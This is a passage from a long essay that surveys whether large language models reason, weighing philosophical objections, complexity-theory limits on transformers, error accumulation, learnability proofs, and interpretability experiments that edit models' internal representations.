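If both premises were true, this argument would prove that LLMs don't reason, and it is not an argument from ignorance. Hardly anyone disputes P1 as a rough description, so whether the argument succeeds depends on P2.

Højer supports a view like P2 by treating an LLM as a finite-order Markov kernel, which means its next-token probabilities depend only on a limited stretch of the preceding text. On this view, text that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities rather than an explicit logical mechanism, so nothing guarantees that it will be consistent.

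The description fits too many systems to support P2. A theorem prover could read up to 10,000 characters, work out what follows by fixed logical rules, write one character of the answer, and then repeat the process with that character added to the text. Its next character would depend only on a limited stretch of text, so it would also be a finite-order Markov kernel, with probabilities of 0 and 1. Yet it would have the kind of mechanism that Højer contrasts with statistical regularities. To show that an LLM has no such mechanism, he would need evidence about that LLM's particular kernel. LLMs do lack a guarantee, but so do people.

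Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, defends the same conclusion with an analogy from stage magic. However good Penn and Teller's tricks become, everyone knows they aren't magic, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method. Feser holds that computers also use the wrong kind of method, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols, such as the shape of the word "love", and not to their meaning. Because shape and meaning usually go together, a program can write convincing text without grasping any of it. Feser presents this as a conceptual point about the method, not as the best explanation of some evidence.

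Feser's point doesn't affect the performance sense, because the analogy doesn't hold there. A conjuror only appears to saw a woman in half, whereas a valid proof written by a computer really is valid. If a conjuror produced rabbits that the audience could take home, people would accept that the rabbits were real and argue only about where he got them.

In the process sense, Feser's premise about symbols seems true of neurons too, since they respond to chemicals and voltages and not to what a signal means. Feser can accept this because he argues elsewhere that the human intellect is immaterial. Those who deny that networks reason but think that people reason with their brains need another argument.

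### Vannacci's asymmetry

Instead of relying on P2, a denier can argue that token prediction already explains what an LLM does, so nobody needs to suppose that it reasons. Vannacci (2026) makes this argument about intelligence in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* replying to Chen and colleagues. In his view, they treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and judge both by their outputs, a symmetry he calls "fictitious".

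Vannacci says that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, from which people formed the concept of intelligence. Nobody fully understands the mechanisms that produce it. When we call a person intelligent, we have no alternative explanation for their behaviour and don't need one. LLMs, by contrast, are artefacts, and we know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, without appeal to understanding or intelligence. He allows that artificial general intelligence may be possible, but to establish it, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

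In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer Italian version, Vannacci answers the objection that nobody can follow what happens inside an LLM. He says that an LLM's complexity often makes it hard to retrace the steps to a particular output, but that a complex system isn't opaque in principle if we know its architecture and objective. He adds that our ignorance about human thought doesn't justify saying that we don't know how our own machines work. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses our ignorance about the brain to make LLMs seem mysterious.

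### Could a brain meet the demand?

No LLM could meet Vannacci's demand if we take it literally. Every token comes from arithmetic on the model's weights, so a token that the mechanism couldn't account for would be a sign of faulty hardware.

The same problem would arise for brains if neuroscientists could trace every word a mathematician says back through her neurons to chemistry and physics. They would then have a sufficient explanation of her behaviour that didn't mention intelligence. By Vannacci's standard, her theorems would no longer be evidence that she was intelligent, although she had done nothing differently. Only a mind that acted on the brain from outside physics could meet this standard.

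Some philosophers think that a complete physical explanation leaves no causal role for beliefs and desires. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Jerry Fodor's reply that if his wanting something isn't literally responsible for his reaching for it, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world".

Vannacci's asymmetry is easier to defend if "mechanism" is read less literally. His Italian essay describes the mechanism as producing coherent sequences by statistical optimisation over an enormous body of text. If that means imitating the text, a system could meet the demand by getting right what is hard to imitate, such as Cara's twenty buildings, as people often do. The asymmetry would remain, but as a difference in the evidence, because training on human text provides a rival explanation for an LLM's successes, which is also Maudlin's worry about fake fruit.

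On this reading, whether the known mechanism is sufficient depends on what the models can do. Vannacci's letter appeared in April, a month before OpenAI announced the unit distance proof. Imitation explains why the proof reads like number theory, but does not explain well why it is valid.

In a thought experiment by Gilestro, an LLM identical to a familiar one in its inner workings and behaviour turns up in an alien probe. Many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than the familiar one. Gilestro accepts that a system's origin is real evidence and that a sceptic may reasonably take it into account. For him, the open question is how much it should still count after a lot of other evidence has come in.

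A defender of Vannacci could also explain why people would still count as intelligent after neuroscientists had explained how the brain works. People are the standard examples of intelligence, so the word refers to whatever goes on in them when they follow an argument. Explaining that process wouldn't show that people lack intelligence, just as discovering that water is H₂O didn't show that it wasn't water. LLMs aren't standard examples, so this argument doesn't apply to them. They might resemble people only outwardly, as heavy water, in an example of Feser's, is clear and liquid like ordinary water but has a different nature.

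I find no fault with this as a defence of people's intelligence, but it replaces Vannacci's question.

The issue is now whether an LLM's mechanism is of the right kind, rather than whether its behaviour goes beyond that mechanism. Nobody can tell this from the training objective alone. If Vannacci is right that we don't yet understand the human mechanism, we also can't fully compare the two, which is a reason to withhold judgement.

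### When another explanation makes reasoning superfluous

Grzankowski and colleagues analyse a whole family of arguments like Vannacci's, which use the causes of an LLM's behaviour to stop that behaviour from counting as evidence of a mind. Some of these debunking arguments say that a mental explanation is superfluous because another explanation is enough. Others say that the causes exclude a mental explanation. Both can appeal either to the model's training or to how it computes its answers. For the flag puzzle, the four combinations might look like this:

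| | Reasoning is superfluous | Reasoning is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | The training text contained many similar puzzles, which is enough to explain the "No". | Only someone who has argued with other people can reason, and the model learned from text. |
| **Computation** | "No" was a very probable next token, which is enough to explain it. | The "No" came from multiplying matrices of numbers, and only a living body can reason. |

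An argument that reasoning is superfluous has to meet two conditions:

- **Competition.** Accepting the debunking explanation means rejecting the mental one.
- **Better explanation.** The debunking explanation is the better of the two.

Explanations of the same event at different levels are often compatible. Ann raises her hand because she wants to ask a question, and also because certain neurons fired. Someone who argues that a model multiplied matrices and therefore didn't reason must either accept that Ann's neurons fired and therefore she didn't want to ask a question, or explain why her case is different.

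Training a model to predict text doesn't rule out reasoning, because some of the text contains logic problems. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", where predicting the next word is a logic problem. A model might solve it by rote, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

They concede that the two explanations sometimes compete. People often write about what they feel, so a model trained on their text could report pain whether or not it felt any. Such a model could also explain an answer fluently whether or not it had reasoned, but the same isn't true of getting all of Cara's twenty buildings right.

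Where the explanations do compete, deniers usually say that theirs is better because it is simpler. Simplicity settles the matter only if the explanations are otherwise equally good. "It predicted the next token" fits the answers "No", "Yes" and "cannot tell" equally well, so it gives no reason to expect one over another. As *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out, users wouldn't be satisfied with just any next token. Grzankowski and colleagues compare such explanations to the statement that all human behaviour is matter in motion, which is true in principle but doesn't help predict what anyone will do.

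*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) suggests weighing an explanation's simplicity against its accuracy about what would happen in other circumstances. The explanation that an apple wants to reach the ground is about as simple as gravity, but it probably makes more wrong predictions about those circumstances. Explaining why someone bought a coffee by describing her cells is far more complex than saying that she wanted one, and the extra accuracy doesn't justify the complexity. By this measure, "it follows the conditionals" is a better explanation than "it predicts tokens" if it correctly predicts how the answer will change when Cara changes the puzzle. That doesn't establish the process sense for everyone, because another simple hypothesis might predict the same changes.

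A denier could reply that if a model works by predicting tokens, it will fail when a puzzle changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns. A model could also predict tokens by a general method, and then it wouldn't fail. Superficial pattern matching does compete with reasoning as an explanation, and it may be the better one for some models and puzzles, but the evidence for it has to come from tests such as altered problems.

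### When the causes are supposed to rule reasoning out

Someone who argues that an LLM can't reason because of what causes its output has to show that reasoning requires a certain history or makeup, and that the LLM lacks it. This approach has some appeal because of an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and it hasn't drawn him. An ant that happened to trace a valid proof wouldn't have reasoned either.

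The ant was lucky, and its next walk would almost certainly produce a scribble. Luck doesn't explain how a model keeps solving new problems, so anyone who denies that the model reasons must explain in some other way why its history matters.

Emily Bender and her co-authors argued in their 2021 paper on stochastic parrots that an LLM's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model could learn to represent people's thoughts while learning to predict what they write, and especially while learning from their ratings. They also doubt that cognitive scientists know enough yet to say what a mind requires. Both replies weaken the stochastic parrots argument, but they don't show that LLMs represent people's thoughts or that training history is irrelevant.

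### "Just a next-token predictor"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who dismiss LLMs as "just" something simple without saying what the models lack. They call this "Justaism", a term from Scott Aaronson. Cappelen and Dever had already objected that being an X doesn't mean being *just* an X. Hussain and colleagues also object to the assumption that a system trained for a simple objective must itself be simple.

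If that were true, they say, people would be "just next-child producers", because evolution favoured whatever left more descendants. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel. Evolution shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, and a monk with the same kind of brain can choose celibacy.

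The essay admits that the parallel is slightly inexact. Evolution corresponds more closely to the companies that design AI systems, and token prediction corresponds to the way a brain learns during its lifetime. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. This makes the parallel closer, but the parallel then depends on a theory that could be wrong.

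Hussain and colleagues also mention that the environment in which people evolved may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have encouraged thinking in a way that predicting text doesn't. But they say training could still produce thinking by another route. For instance, a model might predict people's writing better if it captured the aims behind it. They also note that most LLMs now get further training, so it is often false that they have learned only to predict the next token.

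The evolutionary parallel refutes an inference, but it isn't evidence that LLMs reason, and Hussain and colleagues say they aren't making a positive case. Evolution also produced ferns, which are next-child producers and don't reason. We can therefore infer very little about a system from the simplicity of its objective. Hussain and colleagues also don't claim to refute researchers who document specific failures, or philosophers who give a substantive argument that handling symbols isn't enough for meaning.

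They also discuss the claim that an LLM is "just a machine". If thinking is human by definition, it follows that an LLM cannot think. But they consider this definition needlessly restrictive, since scientists have learned a lot by extending concepts such as self-awareness to animals.

### Transparency and the missing property

Gilestro argues that people wrongly hold a machine's transparency against it. Because engineers can describe an LLM's calculations, people see its successes as "mere" calculation, while they treat the brain's obscurity as a sign that the brain is special. A complete description of the brain might make thinking look like mere calculation too.

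He goes too far when he adds that transparency should make us more confident that a system is doing something interesting. ELIZA is completely transparent, and anyone who admires its conversation will probably admire it less after reading its program. Whether looking inside a system should raise or lower our confidence depends on what we find.

Some deniers accept every finding about a model's behaviour and mechanism and still say that it lacks "real understanding". Gilestro asks what difference the missing property makes. Call the property $E$, and let $B$ and $M$ stand for all the evidence about the model's behaviour and mechanism. If $E$ has no observable consequences, then

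$$P(B, M \mid E) = P(B, M \mid \text{not } E)$$

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence can't change anyone's odds. If Ben starts with odds of 1:4 that a model has $E$, he will still have odds of 1:4 after it has proved a thousand theorems and researchers have mapped the whole network. We can have evidence for something unobservable if it has observable effects. Nobody can see dark matter, for example, but astronomers can look for the light its gravity bends.

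Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of accomplished poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent Bostonians signed a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson nevertheless wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro can't see what poem would have changed Jefferson's mind, since Jefferson had decided in advance what she lacked. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the structure of the two arguments, and that nothing in the debate about LLMs compares to the wrongs of slavery.

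Grasp of meaning, as Feser describes it, is close to untestable. He says that programs sometimes make mistakes with unusual uses of words because they don't understand the words, but that a program which stopped making these mistakes would only be a more convincing simulation. This treats the evidence inconsistently. If the mistakes are evidence that a program doesn't understand, their absence must be at least slight evidence that it does.

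Gilestro uses Ockham's razor, the principle of not assuming more things than necessary, to dismiss properties that make no observable difference. A denier could reply that such a property may exist even though nobody can test for it. But then neither the denier nor the affirmer has evidence about whether LLMs have it.

### Naming a property that makes a difference

The denier's best reply is to name a missing property that does have consequences. Gilestro invites this reply and asks the denier to give a test for the property and to explain why it belongs to intelligence rather than to something else, such as consciousness.

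He takes several candidates seriously. One is having a body, which may affect what words mean but doesn't obviously affect whether "No" follows from the premises about the flag. Sensitivity to norms is more relevant. People can recognise that an inference is wrong and revise it for that reason, whereas an LLM may only produce text that usually conforms to the rules. Ben could test this by telling a model that one line of its argument is wrong, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. A system sensitive to the norms should withdraw a bad line, along with whatever depended on it, and defend a good one. A system that only imitates polite conversation would probably apologise in both cases.

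Ben could also say that reasoning requires a single method for all arguments of the same form. A model might instead solve most puzzles with thousands of narrow tricks, such as one for opening hours and another for family trees. Both kinds of model predict tokens, but damage would affect them differently. Suppose researchers disabled the parts a model uses to draw the conclusion about the flag, but left it able to read the puzzle. A model with one method should then also fail on puzzles of the same form about squirgles, while a model with separate tricks should still solve them. Neurologists reason similarly about patients who lose one ability after a stroke but keep another. Ben would have to apply the same standard to people, who may rely on more separate tricks than they realise.

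## Can an architecture be proved incapable of reasoning?

Ben could fully meet the denier's burden, without damaging or testing any model, if he could prove that reasoning requires some ability that no network of a certain design can have. It would follow that no model of that design reasons, however good its answers look.

There are proofs that some simpler systems can't do certain tasks. An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that such a model can't add arbitrary whole numbers. Whatever the fixed length, some numbers are too long to fit within it, and the model can't add digits that fall outside it. Guerzhoy takes the phrase "stochastic parrots" to compare LLMs to n-gram models. But a transformer can attend to all of its input, so proving that transformers can't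 reason would require a different argument.

### A fixed number of layers

Suppose Cara writes a thousand conditionals in random order, such as "If the bakery is open, the bank is open". She then asks a model whether the zoo must be open if the bakery is. Some buildings appear in several conditionals, so there are many dead ends. The model has to work out whether any chain of conditionals leads from the bakery to the zoo, which computer scientists call a graph connectivity problem. An ordinary program solves it easily by marking every building it can reach from the bakery until it finds no more.

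A transformer that has to answer at once can't keep computing until it has solved the problem, because it has the same number of layers for ten conditionals as for ten thousand. A longer list increases the amount of computation it does in parallel, but not the number of steps it can do in sequence.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems that make this limit exact. The theorems compare transformers to circuits of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.) To show that a transformer is no more powerful than these circuits, theorists replace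 each part of each layer with a small circuit and join the circuits. The number of layers is fixed, so the combined circuit also has a fixed depth.

A transformer that answers at once can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, such as multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers. Most theorists believe that graph connectivity is not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Connectivity is among the hardest problems in a larger class called NL, so this limit on transformers depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was still unknown in August whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes another unproved conjecture that theorists use for such limits, about how many rounds of messages a group of parallel computers needs to solve connectivity.

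One limit can be proved without relying on a conjecture. A transformer that stores every number with a fixed number of bits belongs to a weaker class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates and has been proved unable to compute majorities. So no transformer of this kind can tell at once, for lists of every length, whether more than half of the buildings are open. This proves that these transformers can't do a particular task, but it doesn't show that transformers can't reason, since people can't count a million buildings at a glance either.

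### How many links can a real transformer follow?

A transformer that can't solve Cara's puzzle at every length might still solve it at every length she would ever use. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a network with 32 layers can follow many more than 32 links, because it can double the length of the chains it has found in each round. In the first round, it finds every pair of buildings connected by a chain of up to two links. In the second, it joins these into chains of up to four links, and in the third it reaches eight, so seven rounds are enough for 128 links.

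Their construction uses two layers per round and 18 others. For a puzzle with $n$ buildings, it needs

$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. So 32 layers are enough for 128 buildings, and 80 layers are enough for about 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal mention versions of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with these numbers of layers.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, about 2.1 million for 128 buildings and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. Some of its attention also uses later text, which chat models can't do. A better construction might avoid these requirements. In any case, someone who denies that a model reasons can't conclude from its layer count alone that it can follow no more links than it has layers.

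A fair comparison between models and people should let the model write, because people would use pen and paper to solve the puzzle. If a denier insisted that a reasoner must solve it at any length without writing anything down, people wouldn't count as reasoners, because no person could do that with even 128 shuffled conditionals.

### What writing adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much a transformer gains from intermediate tokens. A model reads what it has written, so writing a hundred tokens takes it through its layers a hundred times in sequence. What it can do depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length $n$ of the input:

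| Intermediate tokens | What the architecture can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Keep track of a system with a fixed number of states through $n$ changes |
| About $n^2$ | Solve graph connectivity |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, $\log n$ is about 10 and $n^2$ is a million. The second row gives a tighter limit from their 2025 paper. The claim that $n$ tokens add anything also depends on an unproved conjecture, in this case that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls this conjecture widely believed.

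The proofs construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, but at each step it can write a token recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far, looks back to the last time the machine was in that position, and reads what the machine wrote there.

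Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind in ordinary use, can simulate any Turing machine if they can generate an unlimited number of tokens. Earlier proofs assumed idealised attention and unlimited precision. Real models have a limited context window, but a person working with a limited supply of paper faces a similar constraint.

These results mean that if a Turing machine can do what reasoning requires, nobody can prove that transformers with an unlimited chain of thought cannot do it. Someone who still claims that the architecture is incapable of reasoning would have to argue that reasoning requires more than a Turing machine can do. Roger Penrose has used Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue this about human thought, but his argument applies to computers in general and does not depend on the design of transformers.

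### Errors that accumulate

A longer chain of thought also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each of $n$ steps independently goes wrong with probability $e$, they all succeed with probability $(1-e)^n$, as with slips in the Tower of Hanoi. At 99.9% accuracy per step, 1,000 steps all succeed about 37% of the time, and at 99%, about once in 23,000 attempts. However small $e$ is, the probability approaches zero as $n$ grows, and some people conclude that a system that writes one token at a time can't reason at length.

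The formula is correct if every step matters, errors are independent and none are corrected. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute these assumptions. They report that only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, which would be 50 to 100 tokens in a 1,000-token text. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each of those right and never failed on the others, the whole text would be right between 37% and 61% of the time. They also say that a model tends to make different mistakes in different attempts, so taking the most common answer removes many of them.

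Checking changes the calculation even more. Suppose a model checks each step and redoes it whenever it finds a mistake. If the check catches a fraction $c$ of mistakes and never rejects a correct step, the probability that a step ends up wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}$$

With $e$ at 1% and $c$ at 99%, about one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely correct about 90% of the time. If the check catches only 90% of mistakes, that falls to about 36%. So the argument needs evidence about how well models catch their mistakes, as well as how often they make them.

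Some of that evidence is unfavorable to the models. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of different lengths. On average, their accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower with 95 steps than with 5, and they rarely recovered after giving a wrong first answer. Being free to keep writing therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will correct its mistakes, although the finding about recovery doesn't count mistakes that a model may have corrected before its first answer.

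Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and adding them as separate tasks. When they had to do both and keep a running total, their accuracy on each turn kept falling as the task went on. It would have stayed the same if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, so the simple formula is too optimistic for these models.

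*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) turns the argument into a theorem, in which a model's advantage in choosing the right step shrinks exponentially over a long chain. But the theorem assumes that each step reduces the advantage by a constant factor, and the paper says it doesn't derive this assumption. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that real models can't reason would have to show that the assumption holds for them. The paper also finds that splitting the work into shorter segments, with a reset between them, keeps errors from building up. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove a lemma, check it, and then use it without repeating its proof.

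The accumulation of error is a good reason to expect unreliable answers on long tasks, but it isn't a proof that transformers can't reason.

### Is human-like thought too hard to learn?

Even if a transformer with the right weights could reason, training might have no realistic chance of finding those weights. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove a similar result about human cognition in general. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free samples of situations and of what people do in them. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The goal is to find a program of limited size that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. With two possible behaviours, only one of them human-like, being right 51% of the time could be enough.

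Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can do this in a feasible amount of time. Their proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and a promise that either a small, efficient program gets every answer right or no small program does noticeably better than chance. According to an earlier theorem, no efficient method can always tell which is true.

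Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new samples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist; otherwise, we could conclude that none existed. Repeating this enough times would make the conclusion reliable. We would then have an efficient way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no efficient solution, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

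Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind. They apply the same conclusion to particular abilities such as reasoning, because people can reason about an unlimited range of situations.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the step that runs Ingenia's method on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the samples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns that no person would produce. A method could therefore work on human behaviour and still fail on these samples. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

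To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that networks can't feasibly learn to label those photographs, although they learned to do so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues say their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since Ingenia has perfect data and real engineers don't. Guerzhoy replies that perfect data makes the task easier, but allowing arbitrary data may make it harder. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess.

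A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes patterns too hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They often use pen and paper, and if the training data include what they write down, the learning problem may become easier. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like cognition *can* be learned, but leaving the question open is enough to return the burden of proof to van Rooij and colleagues.

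They also tell anyone impressed by current AI that if you think your AI is very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". That would be a fair inference from a sound theorem, but without one it is a prediction about how future tests will turn out, and it needs support like any other prediction.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy raises another difficulty for deniers who think human minds are physical. If no physical process could feasibly produce a system with human-level language, evolution must have done so by an exponentially unlikely accident. A denier can avoid this by claiming only that training on data could not feasibly produce such a system, but then has to explain what evolution had that training lacks.

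### What a network can express and what it learns

People who claim that neural networks reason can misuse theorems too. The proof that transformers can solve every polynomial-time problem if they write enough tokens is about the architecture, not any particular model. Theorists choose the weights by hand, often for an idealised version of attention. They could just as easily choose weights that make a transformer answer "No" to every puzzle, which would not be evidence about how ChatGPT behaves.

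To conclude from such a theorem that a particular model reasons, Ann has to show that training finds suitable weights and that this model uses them for the puzzle in question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) separates what an architecture can represent from what finite networks achieve, and concludes that practical transformers "operate far inside that boundary".

Training sometimes finds what theory allows. Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on 100 million sequences of instructions for rearranging five objects, a task similar to following cups in a shell game. After each instruction, the network had to give the resulting order. The researchers then measured the longest sequence each network could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four needed in their most efficient theoretical construction. Doubling the width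 of the layers let a network follow only about seven more instructions. Both results fit the theory's prediction that this task needs depth much more than width.

As with other small transformers, the result may not carry over to an LLM trained on ordinary text, where problems like Cara's may be rare and shortcuts may usually work.

Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments, when stated precisely, are also about learning. For instance, the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that human-level language requires a model of the world and that LLMs lack one. Large enough networks can probably represent such a model, so the disagreement is about whether training on text produces one, which no theorem about expressive power can settle.

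Showing that an LLM had learned the doubling method would not be enough either. The LLM might use the method on lists of invented names and still answer "yes" about the bakery and the bank because they are usually open at the same time.

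## What has been found inside the networks?

Cara can't tell from the LLM's "yes" about the bakery and the bank how it got that answer, but she might be able to tell from the computation inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations inside trained networks and test what they find by intervening. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how models do it. Researchers have closed only a small part of the gap, but their results already rule out some of what affirmers and deniers say.

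### Changing an inner step

Ann claims that a model works back through the flag puzzle's conditionals, while Ben claims that it only completes a template. An experimenter can test Ann's claim by looking for an internal state that represents the closed museum, changing it, and seeing whether the answer changes as she predicts. If Ben is right, there may be no such state, or changing it may make no difference.

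Researchers can often decode a fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units pass on, but Millière and Buckner point out that the network may not use that fact. To show that it does, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the network's behavior changes. In a study Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about whether a noun was singular or plural made the model worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

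The best-known early successes were with small networks. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's activations, and when they edited the activations to change that state, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network turned the numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometric identities. Both networks had learned more than a list of memorised answers, but each had learned only one narrow task.

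*How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) studies a case closer to the flag puzzle. It reports circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, in two LLMs trained on ordinary text, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Interventions gave evidence that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for solving simple logic problems. This supports the claim that the two models, which are small by today's standards, reason in the modest process sense when solving those problems.

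### From Dallas to Austin

The most famous example of an inner step comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The model could have done the same, or it could have memorised a similar sentence and never represented Texas.

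Single units in an LLM are hard to interpret because each one has many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million "features". Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then drew a graph of which features influenced which. In the graph, the Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

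The graph describes the replacement model, so it gave the researchers only a hypothesis about Claude, which they tested by changing Claude's own activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude gave completions that weren't capitals. Finally, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the original prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

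The last result is the most informative. The prompt still said Dallas, so a model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas should have kept saying "Austin" or given an incoherent answer, not named the capital of California. This is strong evidence that Claude reasoned in the modest process sense on this question, because its answer depended on an intermediate state with the right content and changed to match when that content was altered. The result gives much less support to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, since nobody found a sentence-like representation or a built-in logical rule, and almost none to Boghossian's.

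Ben was partly right too. The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so Claude used both the two-step route and a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they examined. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for instance, one route to "basketball" depended on Jordan and another just promoted the names of sports. It may therefore be better to ask how much an answer depended on each route than whether the model reasoned or recalled it.

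The same paper bears on Floridi and colleagues' claim that LLMs only appear to infer causes from effects. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active even though the prompt didn't mention it, as were features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. So an unspoken hypothesis about the cause helped produce the answer. However, this was a textbook case, and in another, about a man with swollen ankles, the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was weighing the possible diagnoses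 at all.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Newer models give similar results on a larger set of questions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for words that a model is ready to produce but hasn't produced. For each token, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce that token now or later. They could then see which unspoken words were active and swap one for another.

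One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was active inside the model, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried 50 such two-step questions, each time choosing the substitute at random from the same category. The model's top answer fitted the substitute in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

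Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the pattern for "ant" already contained a little of the pattern for "6", so that swapping the animals also inserted the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

The researchers also followed Opus 4.5 through a calculation with two intermediate results, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers reached the top of the list of unspoken words in the order the calculation requires, with 21 first, 42 several layers later, and 49 only in the last layers.

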